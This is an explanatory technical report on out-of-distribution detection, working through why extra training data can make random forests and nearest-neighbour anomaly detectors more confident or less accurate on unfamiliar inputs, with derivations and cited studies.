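# When More Training Data Makes a Model Worse at Recognising Unfamiliar Inputs

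## What it means for a model to notice an unfamiliar input

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has only those two categories, so when shown an aeroplane it can only answer "cat" or "dog". Training strengthened whatever features separate cats from dogs, such as the shape of the ears or the length of the muzzle, so if the aeroplane's nose resembles a muzzle, the classifier will confidently answer "dog". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that asking which class fits an input better is different from asking whether the input is unfamiliar.

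A classifier with two classes, cat and dog, cannot give a third answer. The last layer of the network produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share for "cat" is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the cat score minus the dog score. Cat and dog scores of 4 and 1 give "cat" a share of 0.95, and so do scores of −3 and −6, although both are low, because only the difference matters. People usually read the larger share as the model's confidence.

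Research on this problem has been called out-of-distribution detection since about 2017. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to a "closed-world" assumption: developers train most models as if every future input will come from the same source as the training data. In practice, people upload selfies to food classifiers, and self-driving cars encounter objects that were in none of their training images. More training usually helps a model with the inputs it was built for, but it is less clear whether it helps with unfamiliar ones. For some models, researchers have reported or predicted that learning more about the subject makes the model more confident, and wrong, on inputs unlike anything it was trained on. These models include random forests, nearest-neighbour anomaly detectors, Bayesian models, ensembles, image classifiers and large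 language models.

### New appearances and new classes

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. In covariate shift, the input belongs to a known class but its appearance has changed. For a classifier trained on ordinary photographs of cats, a cartoon or thermal image of a cat is an example, and "cat" is still a label the classifier can give. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a novel class, which appears in use but had no examples in training. If the training data included no aeroplanes, the classifier has no correct label for a picture of one.

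Papers define "OOD" differently. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detection with ensembles, counts the cartoon cat as in-distribution because a decent classifier ought to recognise it, and reserves detection for new classes. It also separates near-OOD inputs, which differ from the familiar ones only in class, from far-OOD inputs, which also look different and are therefore easier to catch. A fox would be a near-OOD input for the cat-and-dog model. Benchmarks often mix differences in class with differences in appearance. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) points out that both occur together when researchers test a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on scene photographs from a collection called Places, so a good result could reflect either. This report uses "OOD" in its wide sense and "novel class" for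 cases like the aeroplane.

The definition also works poorly when the training data cover nearly everything. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, learned from so much material that "different from the training data" no longer picks out a useful set of inputs. Researchers have instead settled on calling an image OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has listed, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes. The same problem arises with language models, where researchers often look at abstention instead, meaning whether the model declines to answer or says that the answer is not known.

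### Accuracy, calibration and novelty awareness

Three properties of a model are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often the model is right on familiar inputs. Calibration is whether its confidence on those inputs matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Novelty awareness, as this report uses the term, is whether the model's outputs or internal features separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

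A model can be well calibrated but inaccurate and unable to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, give the example of a model that ignores its input and spreads its confidence evenly over the classes. If there are two classes and half the photographs show cats, the model outputs 0.5 every time and is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than a coin toss. It also outputs 0.5 for a photograph of an aeroplane, which belongs to neither class, so its confidence can't be used to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

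The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 54 right, and makes 40 at 0.7 and gets 24 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

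Every term in that sum comes from the test set, which normally contains only familiar inputs. Two cat-and-dog models that give the same outputs for every cat and dog therefore have the same ECE, even if one outputs 0.5 for aeroplanes and the other outputs 0.99. A model with a perfect ECE could still behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs.

Huang and colleagues added a penalty for miscalibration to the training of two image classifiers, an ordinary network and a Bayesian one (which keeps a spread of plausible parameter values instead of a single set). Expected calibration error on familiar images fell by more than 20% for the ordinary network and by half for the Bayesian one, but detection of images from a different collection did not reliably improve. Training the networks in a separate step to have low confidence on a supply of unfamiliar images did improve detection, though it can worsen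 calibration on familiar ones.

Calibration may also worsen when the appearance of the inputs changes. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting how models perform on shifted data, found that calibration error was much higher on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, than on ImageNet itself. The problem is worse for a novel class, because every answer from the model's fixed list is wrong. Accuracy is therefore zero, and any confidence the model assigns to an answer is too high.

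### Scoring novelty

Researchers measure novelty awareness with a novelty score, a number computed for each input that should be higher when the input is unfamiliar. The simplest score is 1 minus the model's confidence. Others use distances between internal features. Researchers then set a threshold and accept inputs that score below it as familiar.

AUROC, often shortened to AUC, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so if training raises every confidence but keeps the order the same, it does not change.

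FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better, and a score no better than chance gives an FPR95 of 95%. Some papers reverse the definition. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (2025) sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of outliers, then measures the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags. FPR95 figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

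A model can be very accurate on familiar inputs and still be very poor at recognising unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model, after it had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right on 96.3% of familiar sentence pairs. They then gave it pairs from QNLI, a dataset built from questions and candidate answers, and used several measures of its uncertainty as the novelty score. FPR95 was above 92%, hardly better than accepting inputs at random.

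### When confidence rises on everything

Suppose that further training raises a model's average confidence from 0.80 to 0.95 on known classes and from 0.60 to 0.70 on a novel class. These averages don't settle whether the model has become worse at noticing the novel class. It is more confident in its answers on that class, which are all wrong, but the gap between the two averages has widened from 0.20 to 0.25.

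AUROC and FPR95 depend on how individual confidences are spread around the averages, so the averages alone cannot settle the question. The table shows two possibilities for the later model, both with every known input exactly at the average confidence for known inputs. In the first, all novel inputs have a confidence of 0.70. In the second, a third of them have a confidence of 0.98 and the rest 0.56, which also averages 0.70. The last row is for an operator who set an alarm for any confidence below 0.65 while using the earlier model and never changed it.

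| | Earlier model | Later model, novel inputs all at 0.70 | Later model, novel inputs at 0.98 or 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between averages | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| FPR95 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Novel inputs caught by the old alarm | 100% | 0% | 67% |

In the middle column, the old alarm catches nothing, but AUROC is unchanged. The operator could fix this by moving the alarm to 0.90, and could find that value using only familiar inputs. The loss in the right-hand column is more serious, because a third of the novel inputs now look more familiar than the familiar ones, and no confidence threshold will separate them. So a report that a model "became more confident on unseen classes" may mean that the model has lost the ability to tell those classes from familiar ones or that the threshold needs resetting, and the average confidence is not enough to tell which.

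### Two kinds of uncertainty

Much of the theory divides uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right. More data can reduce only the epistemic kind. If a photograph is so blurred that cats and dogs look the same in it, more photographs of that quality will not help. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, distinguishes them by noting that someone who knew the exact probability of each label for a given input would have no epistemic uncertainty about that input, even if several labels remained possible.

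Epistemic uncertainty seems like the natural signal for novelty, since a model should be unsure about an unfamiliar input such as an aeroplane. But softmax probabilities are a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2026), a critique of current uncertainty measures, cites the view that the spread of these probabilities reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty. It adds that definitions of epistemic uncertainty still vary between papers.

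Whether more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty also depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows this with a small example. A machine has two buttons. The left one gives a new fair coin flip on every press. The right one always gives the same result, heads or tails, fixed in advance by a fair coin flip that nobody saw. All the training data come from the left button, and the task is to predict the right one. The uncertainty is entirely epistemic, because anyone who saw the hidden flip would have none. It stays at one bit however many times the left button is pressed, but a single press of the right button removes it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) gives the general rule that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource, such as more examples, additional measurements or a richer class of models.

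### Four things called "more data"

The phrase "more data" needs the same care, because claims about its effects mix at least four changes. A developer may collect more examples of the same classes, which for the cat-and-dog model means more cats and dogs, as when pressing the left button again. A developer may instead add new classes or more variety, such as foxes, cartoons and vehicles, so that some previously unfamiliar inputs become familiar.

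With language models, "more training data" often means a larger model trained on more text, which makes it hard to tell whether the size or the text caused a difference in results. It can also mean further training stages. A base model has learned only to predict text; post-training then turns it into an assistant using worked examples, human preferences or automatic grading. This may add few facts about the world but greatly change when the model answers and how confidently. For each case below, this report states which of the four changed.

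The standard way to show the effect of adding more examples of the same classes is a learning curve, which plots a model's error on fresh inputs against the number of training examples, averaged over many random draws of the training set. (*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) distinguishes curves by sample size from other kinds, such as curves by number of training iterations.) *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) reports that most researchers expect error to fall as examples accumulate, but it documents many exceptions. These include curves where error rises to a peak and then falls again, and curves that "dip", where performance improves, then deteriorates and never recovers, however much data is added.

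There have been surprisingly few proofs that more data must help, even for textbook methods. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) gave the first substantial guarantees for maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a statistical model. Its proofs came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The guarantees cover cases such as a bell curve of unknown width, but they require the data to come from the family of distributions the model assumes, and there are counterexamples when the data do not.

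In practice, only a minority of learning curves get worse with more data. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) computed learning curves for more than twenty standard methods on 72 carefully chosen datasets. About 11% of the curves got significantly worse at some point, and 7% dipped, though the tests had a false-alarm rate of up to 5%. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers had some of the lowest rates of irregular curves, at 3.0% and 3.8%. But the curves measure error on new inputs from the same source as the training data, so either method's curve could keep improving even if the method became worse at recognising a novel class as its training set grew.

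## Random forests: growing agreement on classes they have never seen

A random forest is a classifier made of many decision trees, often several hundred, that vote on the answer. Forests are popular for data in tables, such as loan records or patient files. Training on more examples rarely increases their error on familiar inputs, but it may make them worse at recognising unfamiliar ones. As a forest trains on more examples of the same classes, its trees should agree with each other more, and they will also agree more about some inputs that belong to none of those classes.

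### How votes become confidence

A decision tree sorts an input with a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one feature with a threshold. To classify animals from their measurements, the first question might be whether the ears are longer than 8 cm and the next whether the muzzle is longer than 10 cm. Each question is called a split, and the end points are called leaves. The training procedure tries many splits, keeps the one that best separates the classes, then repeats this within each resulting group. It usually stops when every leaf holds training examples of only one class. A new input gets the class of the leaf it lands in.

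Trees grown in the same way from the same data would be identical, so the method adds randomness in two places. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, which is n random draws, with repeats allowed, from a dataset of n examples. A typical tree therefore misses about 37% of the examples. At each split, the procedure considers only a few randomly chosen features. The trees then make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out in the vote.

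If 450 of 500 trees vote "dog", the software typically reports a probability of 0.9. Olson and Wyner (2018), in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, call this practice unprincipled, because the share of trees voting for a class need not be related to the probability of that class. Suppose 70% of animals with certain measurements are dogs, and every tree estimates this correctly. Every tree then votes "dog", so the vote share is 1 rather than 0.7.

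Olson and Wyner's simulation shows that a random forest can classify accurately even when its vote shares are poor estimates of the class probabilities. They drew 1,000 examples with 50 features, only one of which affected the class. The true probability of class 1 was 0.3 when that feature was negative and 0.7 otherwise. A forest that considered 30 random features at each split gave probabilities centred on 0.3 and 0.7, while one that considered a single feature gave probabilities pushed towards 0.5. Both were wrong 30% of the time, the lowest error possible on this task. This can happen because a forest of 500 trees needs only 251 correct votes to get the class right. Olson and Wyner add that forests do tend to give good probabilities in practice, sometimes after a correction, but this applies to inputs like the training data.

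### Leaves that go on for ever

Since each split compares a single feature with a threshold, a leaf is a box in the space of possible inputs. Boxes in the middle of the data are bounded on every side, but the outermost boxes extend outward without limit because there were no training examples further out to separate. If a tree's last split on weight separates animals over 30 kg from lighter ones, a 35 kg dog and a 5,000 kg elephant can land in the same leaf, and the elephant gets the dog's label.

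An input far outside the data therefore gets the same votes as the nearest edge of the data. If the trees agree at the edge, they agree just as strongly a million units beyond it. The same problem affects forest proximity, a common measure of similarity that counts how often two inputs share a leaf. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (Feng, Desai and colleagues, 2024) points out that all the inputs in an unbounded region can have the same proximities to the training data, so proximity alone cannot be used to tell how far away they are.

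This makes forests overconfident, but it doesn't by itself mean that more data makes them worse, because a forest trained on a small dataset also has leaves with no outer boundary. To find an effect that grows with the data, we should look at the empty space between the known classes.

### How more examples can raise agreement in a gap

In a simple example, each input has a single feature. Class A is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 2 to 3, so no training data lies between 1 and 2. Each tree trains on n fresh examples of each class and makes one split, midway between its largest A and its smallest B. After training, the forest is given an input from a novel class with a value of 1.6.

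With few examples, the trees disagree about it. A tree whose largest A is 0.7 and whose smallest B is 2.6 splits at 1.65 and votes A. Another, with 0.95 and 2.04, splits at 1.495 and votes B. Write a for the distance from the largest A up to 1, and b for the distance from 2 up to the smallest B. The split then falls at 1.5 + (b − a)/2, so a tree votes A only if b is more than 0.2 larger than a. Both distances average 1/(n + 1), which makes such a difference rare once n is large. The exact chance is:

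P(tree votes A) = n ∫ uⁿ (u + 0.2)ⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 0.8

Here u = 0.8 − a. The factor uⁿ is the chance that all n examples of B lie far enough above 2, and the rest of the integrand is the probability density of a. With n = 1 the integral is 0.8²/2 = 0.32, so 68% of trees vote B. The last column of the table gives the chance that all 100 trees in a forest of such trees vote B.

| Examples per class, per tree | Share of trees voting B at 1.6 | Chance that 100 trees all vote B |
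|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | under 0.001% |
| 5 | 86% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 60% |

None of the added examples came from anywhere near 1.6. They showed more precisely where A ends and where B begins. The trees place their boundaries at the midpoint between the two, which is a convention for dividing up empty space, so as the edges become clearer, the boundaries converge on that midpoint. This is like pressing the left button of the two-button machine described earlier and growing more confident about the right one.

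Changing the alarm threshold may not restore detection. In this example, inputs from A and B always get a unanimous vote, whatever n is, because every split falls between 1 and 2. The novel input is therefore detectable only if at least one tree votes differently from the rest. In a forest of 100 trees, this almost always happens with 10 examples per class, but with 20 the vote is unanimous in 60% of forests. In those forests, no threshold on the vote share can separate the novel input from a genuine B. A forest of 1,000 trees would nearly always contain a few that vote differently, but further training examples would soon make its vote unanimous too.

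Each tree in this example gets fresh data, but a real forest draws all its bootstrap samples from one shared dataset. About 63% of the samples include the dataset's largest A and about 63% include its smallest B, so roughly two trees in five make exactly the same split, and the others split nearby. Bootstrapped trees therefore agree even more than the table suggests. Olson and Wyner give single-split trees grown on bootstrap samples as an example of highly correlated trees, for which the estimated probabilities must go to 0 or 1.

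That also weakens the upward trend in agreement. With one example per class, every bootstrap sample is the same, so all the trees agree, voting for B in 68% of datasets and for A in the other 32%. Agreement falls when a few more examples let the trees differ, then rises again as their splits move closer to 1.5. The derivation shows that a forest can become almost certain about a class absent from its training data, but how much of that certainty comes from adding data depends on how much the trees differed at first.

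The position of the novel class also matters. An input at exactly 1.5 splits the vote evenly on average at every n, and one at 10 gets a unanimous vote for B at every n. More data shrinks the zone of disagreement around 1.5, so some novel classes that were inside it end up outside.

### Features that would give a new class away

The other cause of false agreement is the choice of features. A tree is built to separate the known classes, so it doesn't split on a feature that is the same in all of them, even if that feature would clearly distinguish a new class. For example, a forest trained on cats and dogs can't split on the number of wheels, because it is zero for every training example. The forest would therefore classify a car by its other measurements.

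Art Munson and Philip Kegelmeyer of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, found a real case in newspaper articles. Their slides, *Estimating Extrapolation Risk in Supervised Machine Learning* (2012), describe 22,926 *New York Times* articles, each reduced to nine numbers that summarise its wording. Nearly all were regional news or paid death notices, and 2.4% were about real estate. Munson and Kegelmeyer left the real-estate articles out of the training half and looked for them in the test half. The forest did not use the third of the nine numbers, which was important for finding the real-estate articles. Munson and Kegelmeyer called this number a "canary feature", after the birds that warned miners of gas.

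In *Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection*, Han, Xu and Guan (2024) isolate the same problem with a simulation. Two known classes differ only on the first feature. A novel class matches one of them on that feature but has much higher values on a second, and eight more features are noise. A detector based on an ordinary forest's probabilities was far worse at flagging the novel class than two methods that could also use unlabelled test inputs, although all three kept the correct label for about 95% of the known inputs.

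More data could plausibly make this worse, though neither experiment tested that. In a small dataset, a useless feature sometimes appears to separate the classes by chance, and these chance patterns differ between bootstrap samples. Some trees therefore split on the canary feature, which can lead the trees to give different predictions for a novel input. With more examples, the chance patterns weaken and the trees split on useful features more often. Random feature selection limits this effect, because sometimes the candidates for a split include no useful features. Neural networks can also ignore unhelpful features.

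### What happened as training sets grew

*Magnetic Resonance Imaging Sequence Identification Using a Metadata Learning Approach* (Liang, Beaton and colleagues, 2021) is a rare study that reports a forest's confidence at several training sizes. Hospitals name their MRI scans inconsistently, so the researchers trained a forest to identify each scan's type from 18 technical settings stored with the image, such as timings and the scanner's manufacturer. They used seven scan types and between 20 and 1,200 training scans of each. As the training set grew, the forest's confidence on new scans moved clearly towards 1.0. With about 800 training scans per type, accuracy was consistently above 99.9%.

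Those fresh scans all belonged to the seven known types, so the rise in confidence was justified. The researchers also tested the forest on types withheld from training, and it did much better than the one-feature example would suggest. After training on 1,200 scans per known type, its confidence was mostly between 0.25 and 0.45 on scans of blood flow and between 0.4 and 0.6 on scans that map the magnetic field.

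They then set a harder test by withholding functional MRI from training. These scans record brain activity and share some settings with diffusion scans, which were among the types kept in training. The forest labelled 99.5% of the functional scans as diffusion scans, but its confidence was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. When they withheld diffusion scans instead, confidences were in the same range. An operator who sent every scan below 0.8 confidence to a person would have caught most of the withheld ones, but the person would also have had to check 14% of the familiar scans.

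So a large training set doesn't always make a forest confident about new classes. The number of features may explain why this result differs from the one-feature example. Trees that rely on different settings will disagree about a scan that resembles one known type in its timing and another in its image properties. In the one-feature example, the trees had only one feature to use, so they couldn't disagree in this way. But Liang and colleagues tested the withheld types only at 1,200 scans per type, so we don't know whether confidence on those types, or the gap between known and withheld types, would have been larger or smaller at 20.

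Han and colleagues did vary the training size with novel classes in the test set. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the digits 0 to 5 as known classes and 6 to 9 as novel ones. A pretrained neural network first turned each image into a list of features. The methods they compared use conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. It adjusts the cut-offs so that the set contains the right label a chosen share of the time, here 95%. In most of these methods, an empty set means the input fits no known class.

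Han and colleagues found that errors on the known digits fell for every method as the number of training examples per class rose from 50 to 200. But one forest-based method, ACRFshift, got worse at flagging the novel digits, a result they called surprising. They traced it to the method's rule for flagging outliers. ACRFshift gives an input more weight the more it looks like test data and the less it looks like training data. It flags a test input if a held-back group of training examples has too small a share of the combined weight.

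That share depends on how many training examples are in the group, while the cut-off stays fixed. Suppose a novel digit has a weight of 50 and each training example has a weight of 1. With 25 examples, the training share is 25/75, or 33%, which is below a cut-off of 50%, so the digit is flagged. With 100 examples, the share is 100/150, or 67%, and the same digit passes as familiar.

More data did make this detector worse, but that had little to do with trees agreeing. The problem is closer to that of an operator who keeps the old alarm threshold after the training data changes. The experiment also included a method that uses a forest's probabilities directly and recalculates its cut-offs for each training set, and Han and colleagues did not single it out as getting worse.

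The claim that forests become more confident about novel classes as examples accumulate therefore rests on a derivation and indirect evidence. The derivation is sound for a novel class in a gap between known ones, and the canary features are real. The MRI results show that a forest with many varied features can still have low confidence on new classes even when it is trained on plenty of data. An easy direct test would be to withhold one class, train on 20, 100, 600 and 1,200 examples of each of the others, and record the vote shares on the withheld class after each run.

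### Making a forest reject what it does not know

One remedy leaves the forest alone and adds a separate model to judge whether an input is familiar. Munson and Kegelmeyer used a method that trains trees to tell the real training data from imaginary points scattered evenly over the whole space. Its risk score for an input x is:

Risk(x) = f_U(x) / (f_U(x) + f_D(x))

Here f_D is the density of the training data at x and f_U is the density of the even background. In the gap between classes A and B, f_D is zero, so the risk is 1 however strongly the forest's trees agree. The trees trained to separate the data from the background can also use canary features, because a feature on which all the training data look alike is good for distinguishing them from an even background. On the newspaper articles, Munson and Kegelmeyer concluded that a separate model like this was needed because a score based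 on the forest's own proximities was not enough.

An earlier version of their slides describes a team at Sandia whose classifier, a support vector machine, was accurate but struggled with rare anomalies. Munson and Kegelmeyer checked 75 inputs on which the classifier was confident but the risk score was high, and 70 of them were outliers that needed a human analyst. The separate model can also label a region safe too early, after only a few splits. To predict a malware detector's mistakes on files from the following year, Munson and Kegelmeyer found that they also needed the forest's own proximity score.

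Feng and colleagues keep the forest's classifications but use distance to decide when to reject them. They measure how often pairs of training examples share leaves, then rescale the features so that ordinary distances reflect those proximities as well as possible. This avoids the trouble with unbounded leaves. For a new input, they find the most common class nearby, then divide the input's average distance to the nearest examples of that class by its average distance to the nearest examples of other classes. If the ratio is unusually high, they reject the input as unknown.

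In the example with classes A and B, this ratio gets better at separating the novel input from familiar ones as data is added. If we use only the nearest example on each side, the ratio for the input at 1.6 settles near 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, as examples accumulate. For a typical member of B it falls towards 0, because there is nearly always another B close by. The training data therefore contains the information needed to spot the novel input, but voting discards it.

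Feng and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated clusters of points, with three known classes and four unknown ones. It caught 93% of the unknown points and classified 96% of the known ones correctly. The same distance rule without the forest's rescaling caught 77%. An ordinary forest caught none, but it had no option to reject anything, so we can infer little about its confidence from that result. The method also did better than the unscaled rule on flower measurements, handwritten digits and investment funds. It probably still has the canary problem, because the rescaling gives more weight to features that help with classification, and a feature that the forest ignores would count for little in the distances.

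Kernel density forests instead change what the leaves output. An ordinary leaf gives the same output everywhere inside it. A kernel density forest replaces that fixed output with a bell-shaped curve fitted to the training examples in and around the leaf, so the support for each class fades with distance. It also adds a small constant to every class, which evens out the probabilities where all the curves are close to zero. On simulated two-class data, this kept average confidence around 0.5 outside the training region, where ordinary forests stayed close to 1.

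CSForest, the method Han and colleagues propose, adds the unlabelled test inputs to the training set as a separate class and grows trees to distinguish them from the known classes. Regions where a known class is common contain both its examples and test inputs, but regions where a novel class lies contain only test inputs, so no known label gets enough support there and CSForest returns an empty set of labels. Canary features are now useful because they separate part of the test data from everything else.

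The table compares CSForest with conformal prediction applied to an ordinary forest. Each figure is the share of all test inputs, known and novel together, for which the output included a wrong label, and any label counts as wrong for a novel input.

| Data | Novel inputs | Ordinary forest | CSForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits 6 to 9 | 33.8% | 9.1% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | Four types of item | 51.4% | 26.6% |
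| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Four types of object | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Network traffic | 15 new types of attack | 46.7% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-rays | Viral lung disease | 79.3% | 56.6% |

Both methods scored almost perfectly on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the pretrained network's features had already mostly separated the novel classes from the known ones. On the X-rays, CSForest still gave a wrong label more than half the time. Its main drawback is that it needs a batch of test inputs that already contains the novel class, so it can't classify a single new input as it arrives. When Han and colleagues used a batch with only five examples of each digit, the error on the novel digits averaged about 60%.

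## Nearest-neighbour anomaly detectors: an optimal sample size

A nearest-neighbour anomaly detector stores a sample of examples and gives each new input a novelty score equal to its distance from the closest one. If the stored animals weigh 4, 20 and 35 kg, a 30 kg dog scores 5 and a 5,000 kg elephant scores 4,965. The high score marks the elephant as unfamiliar, whereas a random forest classifier might confidently label it as a dog.

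Companies use detectors like this to look for fraud, network intrusions and failing machines, often without labels. The stored sample then comes from the same records that the detector has to search, so it may contain anomalies.

*Defying the Gravity of Learning Curve* (Ting, Washio and colleagues, 2017) argues that storing as many examples as memory allows can make a nearest-neighbour anomaly detector worse. In its analysis, AUROC rises with the number of stored examples up to an optimal size and then falls, even though the extra examples come from the same source as the first ones.

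### Three effects of storing more examples

Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there is an anomaly at 1.3. A detector that has stored a single example, at 0.8, gives the anomaly a score of 0.5. It gives a normal input at 0.1 a score of 0.7, so it wrongly ranks the normal input as more anomalous. A larger sample would cover the normal region better and probably include an example close to 0.1.

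But a larger sample is more likely to contain anomalies, and other anomalies near them then get low scores. If a share α of the data is normal, a random sample of ψ examples contains no anomalies with probability α^ψ. With α = 0.99, this probability is 90% for 10 examples and 37% for 99.

More data also brings normal examples closer to the anomalies. Once the detector has stored an example at 0.99, the anomaly at 1.3 scores only 0.31. Ting and colleagues argue that beyond the optimal size, these shorter distances make anomalies harder to separate from normal inputs.

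### A formula with a peak

From these three effects, Ting and colleagues derive an upper limit on AUROC that is proportional to:

ψ × α^ψ × ρ(ψ)

The first factor, ψ, represents coverage, and the second is the chance that the sample contains no anomalies. The third, ρ, measures separation by comparing two radii for equal-sized balls centred on the stored normal examples. At the larger radius, the balls are just big enough to cover everywhere data occur, including where anomalies lie, and at the smaller, they are as big as they can be without leaving the normal region. ρ is the difference between powers of these two radii, and it generally shrinks as the sample grows.

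Leaving ρ aside, the slope of ψα^ψ is α^ψ(1 + ψ ln α), which is zero when:

ψ = −1/ln α

This puts the peak at about 9 examples for α = 0.9 and about 99 for α = 0.99, so the best sample size grows as the data gets cleaner.

However, AUROC may not start to fall at this peak. The proof averages over the number of anomalies that the sample might contain. It keeps only the case with none, which gives ψα^ψ, and drops the others because together they are of order (1 − α)ψ², which is small for a small sample. Near the peak, though, ψ is about 1/(1 − α), so (1 − α)ψ² is about ψ, while the kept part is only ψ/e, or about 0.37ψ. With α = 0.99, the dropped part is about 99 and the kept part about 37. This comparison is rough because the "order of" notation hides constant factors, but the dropped part is not negligible.

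Dropping those cases is equivalent to giving an AUROC of zero to every sample with an anomaly, and at the peak 63% of samples have at least one. Yet the proof measures each sample only by its normal examples, on the grounds that a few anomalies do little harm. By that reasoning, a sample of 99 with one anomaly should do as well as 98 normal examples. If we keep every case and hold ρ constant, the limit is proportional to the average number of normal examples, αψ, which has no peak. Even if the limit did have a peak, AUROC might not, because it could be well below the limit.

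### When a stored anomaly does harm

How much a stored anomaly lowers AUROC depends on where the other anomalies are. Suppose they all lie at almost exactly 3, like many copies of one fraudulent transaction. A sample without anomalies gives them scores of at least 2 and normal inputs scores of at most 1, so AUROC is 1. A sample that includes one of the copies gives the rest scores near 0, and AUROC falls almost to 0. The average AUROC is therefore α^ψ, and the best sample size is one. But if each anomaly lies far from all the others, storing one does not make the rest look normal, and AUROC may not fall at all.

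The table compares the formula with the case of identical anomalies, for α = 0.99.

| Examples in the sample | ψα^ψ | Average AUROC, identical anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 36.6 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 3.3 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.00004 |

Averaging the distance over many samples makes a detector more robust. If we draw 100 samples of 99 examples, about 37 of them will contain no anomalies. Those samples alone raise the copies' average score to about 0.7, while a typical normal input averages about 0.005, so the detector still separates the two perfectly. With 1,000 examples per sample, every sample will almost certainly contain an anomaly, and the detector fails. The formula's peak at 99 therefore describes neither detector, since the single one does best with one example and the averaged one still works perfectly at 99.

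### What remains if the sample is clean

If the training data contains no anomalies, adding more still shortens the distance from an anomaly to its nearest stored neighbour, but not to zero. The anomaly at 1.3 will always score at least 0.3, because no normal example lies beyond 1, while the scores of normal inputs approach zero. So if the anomalies lie outside the normal region, AUROC approaches 1 as clean examples accumulate.

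Shrinking distances can do lasting damage to detection when the normal and anomalous regions overlap. Suppose normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an anomaly lies at 3. A clean sample of 10 examples has about a 1% chance of including a value above 3, while a clean sample of 1,000 has about a 74% chance. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes a similar problem in classification, where a larger training set is more likely to contain examples of one class that look like members of another.

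In a large sample, the distance to the nearest stored example depends partly on chance and partly on how densely examples lie nearby. Normal examples are about ten times as dense at 2.1 as at 3, so a detector with one large sample will score an anomaly at 3 above a normal input at 2.1 only about 91% of the time (10/11). A detector that stored a single example at 0 would rank the two correctly every time. Averaging over many samples or many neighbours removes most of the chance variation, so an averaged detector might show hardly any decline in this case.

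There is some evidence that detectors can get worse with more training data even when that data is clean. *Securing Your Transactions* (2012) tested several anomaly detectors on business transactions stored as XML documents, training them only on normal ones. Three did best with the smallest training set, of 113 transactions. One detector, GDE, got worse as the training set grew, though less so beyond 400 transactions, while two others improved significantly. Contamination cannot explain GDE's decline, but the learning curves alone don't show whether shrinking distances can.

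### Experiments on eight datasets

Ting and colleagues tested three detectors:

- aNNE averages the nearest-neighbour distance over 100 random samples.
- iNNE also uses 100 samples, but it draws a ball around each stored example that reaches to that example's nearest stored neighbour. An input's score is the radius of the smallest ball that contains it, and an input outside every ball counts as highly anomalous.
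- kNN uses one large sample and averages the distance to the k nearest examples, with k set to the square root of the sample size.

The experiments used eight datasets, each split into halves for training and testing with the same share of anomalies. The samples ranged in size from 1 to 1,000 examples, or from 2 to 1,000 for iNNE. To make the comparison fair, kNN received as many examples as the other two detectors used across all 100 samples, so its largest training set had 100,000. Each point on the learning curves was an average over 20 trials.

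On seven of the eight datasets, all three detectors had their lowest error at a sample size smaller than the largest tested. A curve that levelled off could also reach its lowest point before the end by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all 21 of these curves.

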